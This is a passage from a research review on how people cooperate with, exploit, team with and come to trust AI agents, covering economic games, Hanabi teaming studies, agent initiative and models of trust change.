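So part of the gap in how people treat humans and agents depends on who they believe benefits, a possibility the pooled results on generosity left open. Many workplace agents act on someone's behalf. When a scheduling agent gives up a meeting slot, a colleague loses that slot, and people who know this may treat the agent better than participants treated the AI in the Trust game.

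People don't always cooperate with an agent that has a beneficiary, though. Karpus and colleagues repeated the Trust game with an AI that earned money for the institution it represented, and participants still exploited it. An institution may be too remote to arouse much sympathy. But in the experiments Petrova described, cooperation fell even though there was a person behind the machine.

People may also feel less guilt towards machines because they don't picture a mind on the other side that they could wrong. *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* summarises brain-imaging studies in which people playing against humans showed activity in a region linked to working out what others think, while people playing against machines did not. Unfair offers from humans also set off a stronger response in a region linked to negative emotion than unfair offers from machines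 did.

### Japan and the United States

These reactions may vary by country. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) ran the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the 604 Americans from the earlier experiments. They translated the instructions into Japanese and set payments of similar value. Before collecting the data, they predicted that Japanese participants would also exploit the AI, though perhaps less than the Americans had.

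In the Trust game, 66% of second players in Japan cooperated with a human and 56% with the AI, compared with 75% and 34% in the United States. In the prisoner's dilemma, Japanese participants cooperated about equally often with a human (41%) and with the AI (42%). They also felt guiltier than Americans after exploiting the AI, rating their guilt at 2.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7. Americans who had exploited a human rated theirs at 1.5.

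Algorithm exploitation appears weaker in Japan than in the United States, but the evidence is clear only for the Trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the difference between the countries could easily be chance. The data can't show that exploitation is "absent in Japan", as the paper's abstract claims. Among Japanese participants who knew or expected that the other player would cooperate, 61% cooperated with the AI and 69% with humans, with both games combined. That difference wasn't significant, but the researchers calculated that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

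The reason for the difference between the countries is also uncertain. An earlier study found that people in Japan are more likely than Americans to believe that robots can have emotions, which would make guilt about exploiting them more natural. Karpus and colleagues add that Japanese participants may worry more about their reputation, or may be quicker to imagine a human who gains from the AI's earnings, although no human did in these games. They call all these explanations speculative and use "culture" to mean only country of residence.

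### Telling people that the partner is a bot

One way to avoid this treatment would be to hide that the partner is a machine. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) measured how much cooperation is lost when people are told the truth. In the study, 698 people each played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the same partner, which was a person for about half of them and a bot for the rest. In each group, the researchers told some participants the truth about their partner and misled the others. This separates the effect of the label from that of the partner's behaviour, because 180 people played with a human they believed was a bot.

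The bot used a learning algorithm called S++, which rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes prolonged defection. It was slightly better than humans at getting participants to cooperate, which they did in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans. Cooperation with the bot stayed steady over the game, while cooperation between humans declined. But participants cooperated less with any partner they believed to be a bot, by about ten percentage points, which more than offset the bot's advantage. A bot that disclosed what it was got less cooperation than a human known to be human until late in the game, when cooperation between humans had fallen to the same level.

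The label made no significant difference in the first round, but it did in the second and third, whatever the partner had done so far. A reluctance to cooperate with bots may not show at once because, in a long game, it makes sense to start by cooperating with anyone to encourage them to do the same. The researchers found no sign that the label's effect shrank over 50 rounds.

This reluctance differs from what Karpus found in single games, where defecting earned participants more. In repeated play, people who cooperated more also tended to earn more, both with bots (a correlation of 0.58) and with humans (0.52). Many who held back from cooperating with a bot may therefore have reduced their own earnings. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 people that earlier data suggested they would do better if they treated the bot like a person, but this made no difference. Because the comparison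 uses only participants' choices, it can't show whether they distrusted the bot or cared less about it.

An agent that learns from people who cooperate less can become less cooperative itself. S++ keeps a running estimate of its expected payoff, which starts at the 3 points earned for mutual cooperation. As the estimate falls, S++ becomes less likely to seek mutual cooperation. The estimate fell further when participants knew they were playing with a bot.

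Hiding the fact that an agent is a machine would restore the cooperation, but people can't consent to this case by case, because asking them would reveal it. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues conclude that any such deception would need a general policy that people had accepted beforehand.

### What people think others expect of them

Someone who shares with a machine may be thinking of other people who are watching. *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* (Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies of this with 7,917 people. In their game, a Helper has money and a Beneficiary has none, and the Helper either splits the money equally or keeps it all. A Punisher who sees a Helper keep everything can give up a quarter of their own money to make the Helper lose half. Then a Trustor, who has seen what the Helper or the Punisher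 did, decides how much money to send that player. The amount sent is tripled, and the recipient decides how much to return.

In the main study, a bot could take any role except the Trustor's. The table shows what changed when a human Helper faced a bot Beneficiary instead of a human one.

| | Human Beneficiary | Bot Beneficiary |
|---|---|---|
| Helpers who shared | 86% | 59% |
| Share of the Trustor's money sent to a Helper who shared | 68% | 63% |
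| Share of the Trustor's money sent to a Helper who kept everything | 14% | 27% |
| Punishers who punished a Helper for keeping everything | 48% | 27% |
| Extra trust earned by punishing | 21 points | 5 points |

Sharing with a bot earned people almost as much trust as sharing with a human. The main difference was that Trustors and Punishers were much more lenient towards people who gave a bot nothing. People held bots to the norm of sharing about as strictly as they held humans. When a bot kept everything from a human, 42% of Punishers punished it, not detectably fewer than the 48% who punished a human for the same thing.

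Surprisingly, 59% still shared with a bot, even though a separate group of participants mostly denied that bots want money. Makovi and colleagues suggest that people share with bots to show others, in this case the Trustor, that they are trustworthy. Helpers were also less likely to cite higher moral principles when the Beneficiary was a bot (21%) than when it was human (47%).

People also underestimated how many others thought that Helpers should share, and those who believed in a stronger consensus rewarded sharing more. Makovi and colleagues therefore told Trustors about the consensus. In one study, this raised the extra trust that bots gained by sharing from 44 to 55 points, but didn't clearly change the extra trust for people who shared with bots. In the next study, which used a vaguer message and new comparison groups, the extra trust rose for people who shared with bots but didn't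 clearly change for bots that shared. Both analyses included only people who believed the message. Correcting people's beliefs about the norm may help a little, but it's unclear from these studies whether it helps bots that share or people who share with bots.

### One bot among three people

Most of these games pair one person with one machine, but Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, had three people and a bot play ten rounds of a public goods game together. In each round, every player received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot. The computer multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four, so each token put in returned 0.375 tokens to every player, including the one who gave it. If everyone gave everything, each player ended the round with 150 tokens, but a player who gave nothing while the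 others gave everything would have 212.5.

The researchers told some groups that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. The bot gave everything, gave nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round. After each round, participants saw the group's total but not what each player gave. Of the 236 people who completed the experiment, 122 were told they were playing with an AI.

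Mutzner and colleagues predicted lower contributions under the AI label but found almost no difference. Average contributions began at 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40 in both conditions. The estimated gap was 0.4 tokens, with a 90% interval from 3.75 fewer under the AI label to 2.95 more. The group's behaviour and a participant's own habit did predict contributions. Each extra token from the others in the previous round was associated with 0.14 more from the participant, and each extra token in the participant's own previous contribution with 0.28 more. After the game, participants in the two conditions were also equally willing to cooperate with a group member in a single prisoner's dilemma.

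A formal test, which the researchers had not planned in advance, put any effect of the label below 5 tokens, or 5% of what each player received. Their analysis also treats the 236 participants as independent, although each group included three participants who reacted to the same totals, so the true margin of error is probably wider. About 19% doubted what they had been told about the group's make-up, but excluding them did not change the main result.

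The bot's strategy had no significant effect either. People contributed about the same whether the bot gave everything or nothing, which suggests that they learned very little about the fourth player. Perhaps the label didn't matter because they couldn't credit the AI with a good contribution or blame it for a bad one. Mutzner and colleagues make this point, and therefore limit their conclusion to groups whose members see only totals. The human majority may also have mattered, since anyone who withheld tokens from the AI also withheld them from two other people.

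In the survey afterwards, participants described the AI as trustworthy, fair and part of the team, but saw it more as a tool than a teammate. Those who trusted the AI more contributed more, while those who were more accepting of it contributed less. These results are exploratory, but they are another reason not to treat what people say about an agent as a measure of how they cooperate with it.

### Fair agents and obliging ones

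In the experiments so far, the machine could not talk. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) let 1,152 students in China exchange messages with their partners before each of ten prisoner's dilemmas. The partner changed every round. Some students played with other students, and others with agents built on the language model GPT-4. The researchers instructed each agent to be cooperative, selfish or fair. The cooperative agent sought the best joint result, the selfish one its own gain, and the fair one a balance that slightly favoured itself. In half of the experiment, students knew whether their partner was a human or a machine.

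Students who knew their partner was a machine cooperated with a fair agent about as often as students cooperated with each other. The difference was small (0.11 standard deviations) and not significant, though the researchers report no equivalence test. Students cooperated clearly less with the cooperative agent (0.52 standard deviations) and least with the selfish one (0.97). The pattern was the same when students did not know which kind of partner they had.

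The cooperative agent nearly always cooperated and kept every promise. Students rated it more trustworthy, likable and fair than human partners, but then broke promises to it more often than to humans. Among students who faced cooperative agents, some expected other people to return the agent's cooperation, and others expected them to exploit it. Those who faced fair agents mostly expected others to cooperate. Students' expectations of others were the strongest predictor of their own choices, both among those who played with each other and among all those who played with agents.

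Fair agents sometimes agreed to cooperate and then defected, mainly to avoid risk or an unequal result. Students cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke a promise. Wang, Song and colleagues suggest that these agents behaved like people, who are willing to cooperate but withdraw when others don't. But this is only a correlation, and the three agent characters also differed in their messages, so the broken promises may not have caused the extra cooperation.

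People can still mind the label after they get to know a machine. Ishowo-Oloko's participants saw every move their partner made for 50 rounds, and those who thought it was a bot still held back from cooperating. The students in China saw only one move from each partner, after a short exchange of messages, and treated one kind of disclosed machine like a person. The two experiments differ in country, technology and the chance to talk, so any of these could explain the contrast. But how an agent uses its opportunities seems to matter more than how long people have watched it. Americans exploited agents most when they met the agent only once, had no message from it and knew of nobody who gained from its earnings, which left them little besides the label to go on.

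This is a problem for designers, who usually want an agent to be obliging. Karpus and colleagues warn that people may exploit AI more readily if companies and legislators announce that it will always be benevolent. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that exploitation may become the rule if regulations require an AI system to cooperate with each individual user. But few people would want a colleague's scheduling agent to break its word occasionally, even if that improved cooperation. Other responses to exploitation don't require deceit. According to Mutzner and colleagues, a 2025 experiment by Makovi's group found that people cooperated less when they believed all their partners were machines. Letting players punish each other narrowed the gap, and letting them both punish and reward each other closed it.

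## What must an agent do in a shared task to be seen as a teammate?

In a social dilemma, each player can gain by letting the other down, but many shared tasks offer no such gain. A person and a robot carrying a table through a door succeed or fail together, and they are most likely to fail because one misreads the other. Whether people accept an agent in such a task depends largely on how well it coordinates with them.

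### Joint activity theory

The main theory of this kind of coordination began with the psychologist Herbert Clark's work on conversation. He showed how much two people have to coordinate just to talk, since they must take turns and keep checking that they understand each other. In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) extended his analysis to relay races, road traffic and American football, and then to automation. They call an activity joint if the parties intend to work together and each one's actions depend on the other's. By this definition, two researchers who write separate halves of a paper and then combine them are working in parallel, not jointly.

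One of the three requirements for joint activity is common ground, which is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share and rely on. Some of it comes from earlier training and habit, and the rest builds up as they work. Common ground lets the parties use very short messages. For example, when a relay runner calls "stick", the runner ahead reaches back for the baton. Klein and colleagues treat common ground as a process, because the parties have to keep testing and repairing it.

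Mutual predictability means that each party can anticipate what the other will do and how long it will take. Silence can then be informative, because if a colleague who always reports faults has reported none, there probably are none. Directability means that each party can redirect the other when conditions change.

All of this rests on what Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to support the coordination itself. In their example, adapted from earlier work, Bob doesn't know the way home from a party and follows Alice's car. Alice has to drive more slowly than she would alone and avoid shortcuts that are hard to follow. If a friend made the arrangement and neither is sure that the other agreed to it, small surprises can separate them. For example, Bob might see Alice turn into side streets, decide that she is lost and leave, and she would then circle back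 to look for him. Under the compact, either of them may drop out but has to tell the other.

People seldom say whether they are still taking part in a shared task. Klein, Woods and colleagues point out in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* that partners mostly convey this through subtle signals. A machine may neither give these signals nor notice them.

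### Eight capacities of a good partner

Jeffrey Bradshaw, Paul Feltovich and Matthew Johnson used the theory to list eight capacities that an agent needs in joint activity. The same three researchers had earlier imagined a household robot that helps with a job in the kitchen. In Johnson, Feltovich and Bradshaw (2008), *R2 Where Are You?*, a person who is busy writing asks the robot to fetch a toolbox from the garage, turn off the kitchen water and report when it has finished. With a few details added to their story, the eight capacities look like this:

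- Observability: the robot makes its state and intentions apparent, for example by mentioning that it will go to the garage first.
- Monitorability: the person can follow its progress and hears about possible problems, such as a stiff valve.
- Communicativeness: it is informative and polite, and it suits its messages to the situation. It asks whether the person wants the red toolbox or the black one, and leaves it at that.
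- Self-assessment: it knows its limits. It reports that it can't verify that the water is off, so the person goes to the sink and tries the tap.
- Reliability: it is predictable and dependable. Having heard "black", it brings the black toolbox.
- Directability: it responds to guidance. If the person calls it back halfway to hold a torch, it comes.
- Selectivity: it concentrates on what matters most, so it mentions the doubtful valve and leaves out the mess in the garage.
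- Coordination: it manages the way one step depends on another. The water has to be off before anyone opens a pipe, so the robot doesn't declare the job finished until the person has confirmed that the tap is dry.

An agent can do everything on the list without a face or feelings, so the list is a more practical standard than the humanlike mental models and sense of self that Groom and Nass thought a teammate needed. But Bradshaw and colleagues arrived at the list by analysing how people work together. Experiments are needed to find out whether people notice these capacities in a machine and think of it as a partner because of them.

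### Hanabi

Many of these experiments use the cooperative card game Hanabi. Players hold their cards facing outward, so each sees everyone's hand but their own. Together they must lay out the cards of each colour in order, from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of a limited number of hints to point out all the cards of one colour or one number in a partner's hand. The team loses a life when a player plays a wrong card.

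Hints have to convey more than their literal content. Suppose the red 1 and the blue 1 are on the table, and Anna tells Ben that one of his cards is a 2. It might be the green 2, which nobody can play yet. Ben reasons that Anna wouldn't waste a scarce hint on a card he couldn't play, so he plays the 2. This works only if Anna expected him to reason that way. A partner whose hints follow a system Ben doesn't know will mislead him, however clever the system is.

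Hanabi isolates coordination because it removes most other reasons for a partnership to fail. The players share one score, so nobody can exploit anybody. They can't chat, opt out or win alone. If a person finds one partner better than another, the reason is probably how the person and each partner play together.

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu et al., 2021), people played Hanabi with two agents. One followed rules written by programmers, and the other had learned the game by reinforcement learning, trying out moves and keeping those that led to higher scores. Team scores did not differ detectably between the two agents, but people clearly preferred the rule-based one.

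### Two scales for rating a partner

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, reports a later, larger experiment and introduces two questionnaires. Each has a version for rating agents and an otherwise identical version for rating people. Answers to both run from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree).

The Perceived Cooperativity Scale turns the eight capacities into 14 statements about the partner, such as "the agent was dependable", and covers a single stretch of work. The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements about the relationship, three each on the team ("The agent and I were a team"), on one's own contribution and on the partner's. It covers both contributions because it draws on the evolutionary theory of cooperation, in which cooperating means giving something up so that somebody else benefits.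 Attig and colleagues argue that to feel part of a team, a person has to feel that they are contributing as well as the agent.

In the experiment, 94 students each played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned agent. The rule-based agent's strategy came from human play, and the learned agent developed its strategy by playing with the rule-based agent. Participants found out whether each partner was a human or a machine only after their games with that partner, just before they rated it.

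| Average rating | Human | Rule-based agent | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Teaming perception, overall | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| – the team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| – the partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| – one's own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

How the partner played mattered much more than whether it was a person. The gap in cooperativity between the two agents was about three times the gap between the human and the better agent. For overall teaming perception, the difference between the human and the rule-based agent was not statistically significant.

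Participants knew whether their partner was a human or a machine when they rated it, so that knowledge may explain part of the human's small lead. It can't explain the large gap between the two agents, since both were machines. But the learned agent was probably also a worse player, because agents that learn with a single partner usually make more mistakes and lose more often with anyone else. Participants may therefore have rated it lower for losing games. Siu's result shows that people can dislike a learned agent even when the scores are no worse, so poor play is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Attig and colleagues have not yet tested how closely the ratings follow performance.

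Ratings of the individual statements suggest what players found lacking. The two agents differed most in dependability (4.0 for the rule-based agent and 2.1 for the learned one). Players also rated them very differently on whether they took up information the player had shared, pointed out what was most important and tried to solve problems. The rule-based agent fell furthest short of the human in detecting difficulties on the way to the goal (3.4 against 4.2). Players rated it and the human equally predictable, at 3.7.

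Attig and colleagues suggest that designers use the statements to find out which capacities an agent seems to lack. The data support this only partly. In the Hanabi games, the answers formed a single factor, meaning that someone who rated a partner high on one statement tended to rate it high on the others. Players may have formed one general impression of their partner and applied it to every statement. Results from this scale therefore haven't shown that people distinguish the eight capacities in the theory.

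Participants rated their own contribution about the same with all three partners, even when the partnership went badly. With the learned agent, those who rated their own contribution higher tended to find the agent less competent and less warm. Hanabi may exaggerate this, since its rules give players no way to hold back. Participants' answers to the three statements about themselves were also not very consistent with each other in these games, and Attig and colleagues say the statements need more work. Including them raises the learned agent's overall teaming score to 3.3, so the separate scores are more informative.

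A high cooperativity score doesn't show that people see the system as a partner. In another study in the same preprint, 133 electric-car drivers used the scale to rate a trip planner that chooses routes and charging stops. Their answers were as consistent as those about game partners. The researchers didn't ask the drivers about teaming because they thought the planner had too little agency for the question to make sense. The scale therefore measures how well a system coordinates, whether it is a tool or a teammate.

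### A chatbot that does more than it was asked

In Hanabi, both players want the same thing by design. At work, an agent may misunderstand what a person wants, or pursue something else alongside it. Attig, Winzer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding successful human–AI teaming*, studied this with 182 people who corrected factual errors in short encyclopedia articles. Each worked with four versions of a chatbot, on three articles per version:

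- The focused version corrected the errors and did nothing else.
- The augmented version also supplied sources for its corrections, without being asked.
- The conflicted version corrected the errors but also simplified the text, which went against the user's goal.
- The failed version did not correct the factual errors, and implied that it could correct spelling.

Participants rated the augmented version above all the others on measures including cooperation, warmth, competence and trustworthiness. Both the augmented and the conflicted version took an action nobody had requested, but a person checking facts would want sources and wouldn't want someone to rewrite the article. Attig and colleagues conclude that people welcome an agent's autonomy only as long as it doesn't undermine their goals.

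This refines the earlier finding that autonomy makes an agent seem more like a team member. Initiative helps if the agent has understood the purpose behind the request, which is part of common ground. The experiment can't fully separate initiative from usefulness, though. The augmented version gave people valuable sources that the focused version did not, and they might have liked those sources just as much if they had asked for them. The experiment also didn't test whether people would accept an unrequested action that helped them in a way they hadn't thought of.

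### An agent that never volunteers anything

The software agent in the simulated drone crew, which the researchers called a synthetic teammate, took too little initiative. It could exchange messages with the human members but seldom volunteered information they needed, so each person had to notice what was missing and ask for it. In the terms of joint activity theory, the crew lacked common ground.

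An agent can weaken teamwork between people even when it makes no error in its own job. In experiments by Nancy Cooke and her colleagues, a synthetic teammate volunteered too little information, and the people working with it came to volunteer less themselves. The whole crew then shared too little, even though the humans were able to anticipate each other's needs.

In *Who/What Is My Teammate?*, teams of three humans, three agents or a mix of both ran the police, fire and hazardous-materials services of an imaginary city. A tanker collision, for instance, needed a squad car, a fire truck and a chemical truck, each controlled by a different member. The humans could use a chat window, but the agents did not communicate at all. All-agent teams scored highest, followed by mixed teams and then all-human teams. However, people in mixed teams rated their team's shared understanding 58% lower than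 people in all-human teams did.

These agents sent their trucks to the right places, which helped the score. But they didn't show their teammates what they intended to do, so people had little reason to feel that anyone shared their understanding of the situation. The agents' silence may not be the only cause, because people also knew that some of their teammates were machines, and no condition included an agent that talked. The experiment was also small, with ten teams of each kind, so only ten people worked with two agents. Still, together with Siu's result, it shows that good scores don't make people feel they have a teammate.

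### Warmth, competence and the choice of a partner

If scores don't decide whom people want to work with, people's impressions of their partner may. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) tested this in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* with a computer game called Coins. Two players move around a grid collecting coins of two colours, one assigned to each player. A player earns a point for taking any coin, but if it is the partner's colour, the partner loses more than the player gains. Coins is therefore a social dilemma, and an agent can be skilful, considerate, both or neither.

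Participants played a game with several agents that had learned it by reinforcement learning, and rated each agent's warmth and competence. These ratings predicted which agents participants said they preferred, even after accounting for how well they had scored with each one. In another experiment, participants could choose after each round whether to play the next one with the same agent or alone. Their impressions of the agent predicted this choice better than their scores did.

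That choice is a useful measure of acceptance because it has consequences for the person who makes it. It also resembles a common decision at work, whether to bring in an agent or do the job oneself. But the researchers did not vary the agents' warmth and competence independently of their other behavior, so someone who enjoyed a round for another reason may have both rated the agent as warmer and chosen to keep it.

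Warmth and competence also matter in tasks without a dilemma. Across the Hanabi and chatbot studies, perceived cooperativity had an average correlation of 0.74 with competence and 0.57 with warmth. The feeling of being a team had correlations of 0.66 and 0.56, respectively. Participants filled in all the questionnaires in one sitting, which tends to inflate correlations. It makes sense that competence matters more in Hanabi, where a partner who plays badly is the main threat to the score. In Coins, a capable partner may also take your coins, so competence alone is not reassuring.

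### Training agents for strangers

Learned agents are often poor partners because they practise with copies of themselves and settle on habits that only the copies share. Researchers therefore try to train agents for zero-shot coordination, which means working well with a partner they have never met. They usually have an agent practise with many simulated partners that behave in different ways.

Sheng and Paleja (2026) argue in *Beyond Partner Diversity* that training an agent with varied simulated partners isn't enough. No set of partners covers everything people might do, and an agent that has learned to get along with all of them may be bad at keeping a good routine going with any of them. Their method, Influence-Based Team Steering, adds two bonuses to the points an agent earns in training.

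The first bonus rewards actions that prompt a teammate to follow up. One predictor uses the current scene to estimate how likely a teammate is to take an especially consequential action within the next few steps. A second predictor makes the same estimate but also takes into account what the agent has just done. Suppose that in the cooking game *Overcooked*, putting an onion within a teammate's reach raises the estimate from 30% to 70%. The agent receives 0.4 for that teammate, and the method averages this over all teammates. If the action lowers the estimate, the bonus is zero. Training with this bonus and another for unusual behaviour produces a pool of simulated teams with different routines.

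The second bonus steers play towards the better routines in that pool. A program estimates how closely the current game resembles each stored team and weights each team's quality score by the resemblance:

Q = p₁S₁ + p₂S₂ + … + pₘSₘ

Here p is the estimated resemblance to a team and S is that team's quality, from 0 to 1. Suppose there are two stored teams, with qualities of 0.9 and 0.4. If a game's estimated resemblance is 30% to the better team and 70% to the worse one, Q is 0.55. If those estimates shift to 60% and 40% a few moves later, Q rises to 0.70, and the agent receives a bonus proportional to the 0.15 increase.

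Sheng and Paleja tested the agent in *Overcooked* with 30 people, in teams of two people and one agent. They report that it improved team performance compared with agents produced by methods that rely on variety. Three-member teams are a harder test than most because the agent has to fit in with what the two people are already doing together.

People have sometimes given better ratings to agents that score higher with unfamiliar partners. Strouse and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained an agent with a varied population of simulated partners, including early, unskilled versions of them. People scored higher in *Overcooked* with this agent than with agents trained using older methods, and they also preferred it. But in Siu's Hanabi experiment, people disliked the learned agent even though it was also trained using a method designed for unfamiliar partners.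 The games may explain the different results, since *Overcooked* players can see what the agent is doing and walk around it, while Hanabi players have to work out what its hints mean.

Joint activity theory requires that people can redirect the agent, but this method trains the agent to steer the team towards routines that scored well before. A person without a plan may welcome this, while someone who wants to try a different routine may find that the agent keeps pulling the team back. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale includes a statement about whether the person could influence how the agent proceeded, and responses to it would help distinguish these reactions.

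## How does trust in an agent form, break and recover?

Even an agent that coordinates well makes mistakes. Whether people go on relying on it afterwards depends partly on why they trusted it.

The standard definition of trust, as willingness to be vulnerable, comes from a 1995 paper on organisations by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman. In *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, McNeese contrasts this with John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition for automation, in which trust is an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain. The difference matters because someone can expect an agent to help and still choose not to depend on it, for example when checking its work takes only a moment.

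In Mayer and colleagues' model, trust rests on how trustworthy the other party seems in three respects. For a home robot that keeps someone's calendar, they might look like this:

- Ability is skill in the task at hand. The robot gets dates and times right.
- Benevolence is concern for the other person beyond one's own advantage. The robot suggests a check-up because the person needs one, not because a clinic pays for bookings.
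- Integrity is honesty and adherence to principles. If the robot hasn't confirmed an appointment, it doesn't claim that it has.

Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who study trust in robots, distinguish performance trust, the expectation that an agent is capable and reliable, from moral trust, the expectation that it is sincere and ethical. People seem to separate the two. In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, a laboratory study by Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, a robot's failures of competence affected performance trust, while its failures of integrity did more damage to moral trust.

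People don't completely separate a robot's ability from its integrity. Esterwood and Robert's *Do You Still Trust Me?* describes an earlier experiment that varied a robot's reliability and its social intent. Reliability affected ratings of the robot's ability and integrity, while intent affected ratings of its integrity and benevolence. A low integrity rating may therefore reflect only poor reliability.

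People take about as much risk on a machine as on an equally good human, but they may be less forgiving when the machine fails. A US Air Force Research Laboratory report (AFRL, 2021) found that robots lost more perceived trustworthiness than human partners did after a violation of trust, mainly when the violation was a failure of ability.

### Too much trust and too little

In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) imagine a new home robot that reminds an elderly person of a monthly check-up. The person goes without checking the calendar and finds that the doctor has moved the appointment. This is over-reliance, which means depending on an agent more than its performance justifies. Ignoring every later reminder from a robot that was usually right would be under-reliance. Lee and See argued that designers should aim for calibrated trust, which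 avoids both errors.

Researchers therefore need to know how well the agent performs and which of its suggestions people accept before they can judge whether a high trust rating is good or bad. Counting only how often people follow an agent doesn't distinguish well-founded trust from over-reliance. Even people with calibrated trust will sometimes accept a wrong suggestion, because checking everything takes time, so the pattern over many decisions is more informative than any single one.

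Improving an agent doesn't automatically calibrate people's trust in it. According to *Trusted Partners*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defence researchers have tried to build trust into systems through features such as transparency and reliability. The report considers these features necessary but not sufficient, and says defence research has paid less attention to trust in human-machine teams.

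### How trust changes with experience

Most studies measure trust once, at the end of an experiment. Guo and Yang instead model how it changes after every task. Their model keeps one running score for good experiences with the agent, *a*, and another for bad ones, *b*:

trust = a / (a + b)

The model represents trust as a Beta distribution, which describes how likely each value between 0 and 1 is, and the formula gives the distribution's average. Each success adds a fixed amount to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed amount to *b*. These amounts differ from person to person, as do the starting values of *a* and *b*, which reflect what the person expected before seeing the agent work.

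For illustration, suppose that someone starts with *a* = 8 and *b* = 2, and that each success adds 1 to *a* and each failure adds 4 to *b*.

| Event | a | b | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| One failure | 8 | 6 | 0.57 |
| Sixteen successes | 24 | 6 | 0.80 |
| Another failure | 24 | 10 | 0.71 |
| Sixteen more successes | 40 | 10 | 0.80 |

One failure at the start lowers trust by 0.23, while a success would have raised it by only 0.02. Most of this difference comes from the heavier weight given to failures. The rest arises because trust is already high and so has more room to fall than to rise. Even a failure that added only 1 to *b* would have lowered it by 0.07. Later failures lower trust by less because the person has more experience with the agent, but it still takes sixteen successes to make up for each one.

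The same numbers determine where trust settles. If the agent succeeds in 90% of its tasks, ten tasks add an average of 9 to *a* and 4 to *b*, so trust approaches 9/13, or 0.69. To keep trust at 0.80, the agent would have to succeed about 94% of the time. Trust of 0.69 isn't necessarily too low for an agent with a 90% success rate, because trust on this scale isn't an estimate of that rate, and a failure may harm the person more than a success helps them.

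Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who each controlled four simulated drones with a joystick while looking for threats in the drones' images. Participants could see the display for only one task at a time. The drones also gave automatic threat alerts that were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. After each of 100 trials, participants reported how much they trusted the drones.

To predict one participant's trust, the model used the drones' performance, data from the other 38 people, the participant's first ten reports and every tenth report after that. Its typical error was 0.072 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. Guo and Yang had to simplify those models to use the same data, so the comparison may understate their accuracy. When the new model used a report only every 25 trials, its error rose to 0.085. Researchers using it would still need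 to ask people about their trust, but could do so less often.

For most participants, failures changed trust more than successes did, as the model predicts. Guo and Yang call those who fit the model "Bayesian decision makers". The trust of others, the "oscillators", repeatedly rose and fell. The "disbelievers" reported very little trust throughout, and four participants did so almost every time they were asked. Averaging across all participants would hide that good performance did not raise some participants' trust.

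### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the agent's ability stays the same and that the person learns at once whether each task succeeded. At work, people often find out late or not at all. The elderly person in Guo and Yang's example discovered the robot's error only at the surgery. Someone who never checks an agent's work may miss most of its failures and go on trusting it too much.

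Under-reliance can also sustain itself, because sixteen successes restore trust only if the person gives the agent sixteen more tasks and sees the results. According to the University of Michigan School of Information, Connor Esterwood, who studies trust in robots, warns that a robot that has improved after a mistake may never get the chance to show it. His co-author Lionel Robert adds that people may work around the robot and perform worse as a result.

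In the model, every failure by an agent counts the same, whether it is trivial or serious and whether the agent was mistaken or deceptive, so it is a model of performance trust. A lie about a small matter might reduce trust in the agent far more than an honest error, but the formula has no term for that difference or for any explanation the agent gives.

Factors other than performance also affect trust. Guo and Yang count more than two dozen factors in earlier research, relating to the person (such as age and culture), the system (such as reliability and transparency) or the surroundings (such as competing tasks or an emergency). In a 2011 meta-analysis of trust in robots, Peter Hancock and colleagues found that trust was most closely associated with the robot's performance, and they found little evidence that characteristics of the person mattered. This supports the model's emphasis on performance,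 although the disbelievers show that people differ. *The Role of Ethical and Trustworthy AI Teammates in Enhancing Team Performance*, a review of 37 papers, gives more weight to transparency, explanations and ethical conduct.

In larger teams, other members also affect how much a person trusts an agent. McNeese reports that people trusted an AI teammate less when they became the only human on the team. Lower trust in an AI teammate was also associated with lower trust in human teammates and poorer team performance, though the poor performance may well have caused the distrust. *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examines how trust and distrust spread between teammates, using interviews with 36 people who had worked in three-member teams with an AI. Because distrust can spread, a person may come to distrust an agent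 without having seen it fail. *TIP* (2023) develops a trust model for teams of several people and several robots.

### Apologies, denials, explanations and promises

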